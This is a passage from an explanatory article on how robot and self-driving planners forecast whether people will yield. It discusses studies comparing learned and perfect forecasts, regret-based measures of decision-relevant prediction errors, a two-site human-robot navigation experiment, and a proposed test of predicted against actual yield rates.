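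SMART also learned from recordings, so it may share the errors that make predictors too optimistic. INTERACT's predictor builds on SMART, so if INTERACT drove in SMART traffic, the simulated drivers would tend to yield where the predictor forecast that they would, whether or not real drivers would yield there.

### What perfect forecasts added

If false forecasts cause bad plans, perfect forecasts should improve them. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running each planner with learned forecasts, perfect forecasts and no forecasts for the ten nearest road users, leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. The planners were DTPP; GameFormer, which forecasts everyone together in several rounds; and DIPP, which adjusts an initial plan to fit the forecasts.

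In reactive traffic, a perfect forecast has to depend on the robot's plan, so the researchers used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to generate the vehicles' responses. They used the recorded paths for pedestrians. Val14 has 1,118 mostly routine scenes, and interPlan has 80 difficult ones.

| Planner | Val14: learned | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: learned | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
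|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

Every planner did worse without forecasts than with learned ones, so the planners use forecasts. But perfect forecasts added at most 1.4 points on Val14 and lowered every score on interPlan. In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian with a perfect forecast but avoided the same pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast.

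These results do not show that false expectations of yielding are harmless. With perfect forecasts, DTPP had fewer collisions and better time-to-collision on interPlan, but its overall score fell by 12 points, which hid the improvement in safety. DTPP may handle perfect forecasts badly because it learned its cost function together with its predictor, and perfect forecasts differ from the ones it trained with. The researchers avoid blaming individual planners and suspect a shared weakness in how planners generate candidate plans.

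The Val14 benchmark can also hide false expectations of yielding. Simple lane following solves many of its scenes, so few decisions depend on whether somebody yields. A planner could be wrong about yielding in every contested merge and lose very little of its score.

The researchers concluded that better candidate plans matter more than better forecasts, and built SPDM to generate better candidates. With 60 candidates, it scored 63.66 on interPlan, compared with 41.88 for PDM-Closed. Part of that advantage depends on the traffic model. In the BIBeR study's results for the 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM led PDM-Closed by 22.5 points in IDM traffic but only 9.3 in SMART traffic.

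### Finding the errors that changed a decision

A predictor can be wrong about a distant car without any effect on the robot. Nakamura and colleagues designed their regret measure to pick out the errors that did affect it. After an encounter, the software knows what everyone did. It scores each plan the robot could have chosen against those observed movements, using the planner's own reward R, and compares the best plan with the one the robot executed:

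regret = R(best plan in hindsight) − R(executed plan)

This difference in reward can be misleading when comparing different situations. The stopped-truck collision described earlier had a regret of 11.4. When the robot swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection, the regret was 11.7, although the collision was clearly the worse mistake. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, with P(r) proportional to exp(R(r)), and subtract the probability of the executed plan from that of the best plan. The collision then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

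Suppose the robot enters the junction because it predicts that the driver will yield, but the driver keeps going. Under the first set of junction costs, the robot incurs a cost of 100 when waiting would have incurred 4, so the simple regret is 96.

The regret calculation misses the opposite error, in which the robot waits because it wrongly expects that the driver wouldn't yield. Because the robot waits, the driver does keep going. The calculation holds the driver's movements fixed, so it counts entering as a crash and gives waiting zero regret, even if the driver would have yielded. High regret in a single encounter doesn't prove the forecast wrong either, since the driver may have been one of the few who don't yield, which an accurate forecast allows for.

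In Nakamura and colleagues' 96 simulated driving scenarios, only 7 of the 20 with the largest average position errors also had high regret. The researchers also tried an earlier measure, which flags a scenario if the robot's actual reward falls in the lowest part of the range the planner had predicted. It flagged all 96, which they attribute to differences between the simulated drivers and those in the training data. This made the measure useless for ranking scenarios, but the result is still relevant to optimism because outcomes were consistently worse than predicted. It does not show how many of the bad outcomes involved a failure to yield.

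High-regret scenarios are worth collecting for retraining. Before retraining, the collision cost on the three held-out scenarios described earlier was 10.8. Averaged over three training runs, it fell to 7.5 after retraining on 20 low-regret scenarios, 7.2 after retraining on 20 random ones, and 3.8 after retraining on 20 high-regret ones. Retraining on all 76 available scenarios reduced it to 1.2.

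The group also tried the measure on a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian. Regret was 0.078 when the forecast was right and 0.053 when it was wrong but harmless. It rose to 0.307 when a wrong forecast brought the robot too close to the person. These are single demonstrations, but they show that the method works without a hand-written reward.

### A robot and two people in a small room

Real people can refuse to yield without being programmed to. For *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran 48 sessions in Michigan and Toulouse and analysed 40 of them. Each session put two people and a robot in a space 3.5 metres square. The people carried coloured blocks between tables to build towers, while the robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. Michigan used the slim, 24.5-kilogram Stretch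 robot, and Toulouse used the 227-kilogram PR2.

Each pair of people met five versions of the robot, which shared a planner but differed in their forecasts. One ignored people altogether. The other four predicted their movements, with these average errors:

| Forecast | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep a constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
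| Learned model (HST) | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| People cooperate with the robot (CoHAN) | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

CoHAN plans the robot's and people's paths together, assuming that both sides share the work of avoiding each other. In Michigan, it predicted people's positions less accurately than a forecast that they would stay still.

Stratton and colleagues then measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid future collisions. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative score means moving further into it. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 towards people and people scored −0.04 towards the robot. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. People often ignored the smaller robot and reached around it, but yielded more to the large one. The sites also differed in their participants and culture, so robot size may not be the only reason.

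In the fieldwork described earlier, pedestrians usually stepped aside for delivery robots on pavements, so neither result gives a yield rate that applies everywhere. The Michigan result shows what can happen when a planner assumes cooperation that people do not offer. But CoHAN's designers built in that assumption, so the study does not show that a predictor trained on human data would make the same mistake.

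Lower forecast error went with slightly fewer completed tasks for the people and for the team as a whole, and the robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest. Part of the problem is that average position error does not record the direction of a mistake. Forecasting a person half a metre too far back may make it look possible for the robot to pass in front, while forecasting them half a metre too far forward gives the same error but may make the robot wait.

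### Comparing predicted and actual yield rates

None of these studies reports how often people yielded when the robot's chosen plan relied on it, compared with how often the predictor said they would. Engineers could measure this as follows:

1. They define yielding in advance, for example as the other person slowing by at least 1 metre per second before reaching the robot's path.
2. When the planner selects a plan that crosses someone's path, the software stores the forecast probability that this person will yield. It keeps that figure even if later forecasts change.
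3. The robot carries out the plan, and the software records whether the person yielded.
4. The engineers compare the average forecast with the share of people who yielded, both overall and separately for high and low forecasts.

Encounters in which the robot backs off because the person has not slowed have to stay in the test results, just as they do in training data. Engineers can rerun such an encounter in a simulator without the robot backing off to find out whether the person would have yielded later.

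A second set of runs, in which chance selects the plan, helps to locate the fault. Some invented results show how:

| How the plan was chosen | Average forecast of yielding | People who yielded |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 70% | 69% |
| By the planner | 98% | 90% |

Here the predictor is about right for plans in general but too optimistic about the plans the search selects, which suggests that the search is the source of the error. A similar gap in both rows would suggest a problem with the predictor or its training data. If the predicted and actual rates of yielding were both 90 per cent and the robot still entered at the junction, the planner's objective would be at fault, since entering is worthwhile only when the chance of yielding is above about 97 per cent.

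A test can reveal false expectations of yielding only if some of the simulated people never yield and the robot cannot recognise them beforehand. In the cut-in example, every IDM car brakes, so a forecast of a 100 per cent chance of braking would look perfect. Rhinehart and colleagues included drivers who refused to make room, but they counted arrivals and near-collisions rather than comparing forecasts with how drivers responded.

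The share of people who refuse to yield should vary between runs. One setting should match the best available measurements of real behaviour, because a gap between predicted and actual yielding counts against the predictor's first forecast only in that setting. Settings with more people who refuse test what the robot does once its forecast is wrong, including whether it notices in time to stop. The results should also include how often the robot went first, because a robot that always waits has no failed forecasts but may be frozen.

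Small tests can miss the difference between a yielding rate of 90 per cent and one of 98 per cent. If 90 per cent of people yield, there is a 12 per cent chance that all of the first 20 will. With 400 encounters, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two rates.

A simulator can only return yield rates programmed into it or learned by a model, so the actual rate has to be measured in encounters with people. Companies that run robots in public could calculate it from their logs if the software saves each forecast when the robot commits. Sorting those encounters by type of road user could reveal errors like the one Google corrected for buses in 2016.
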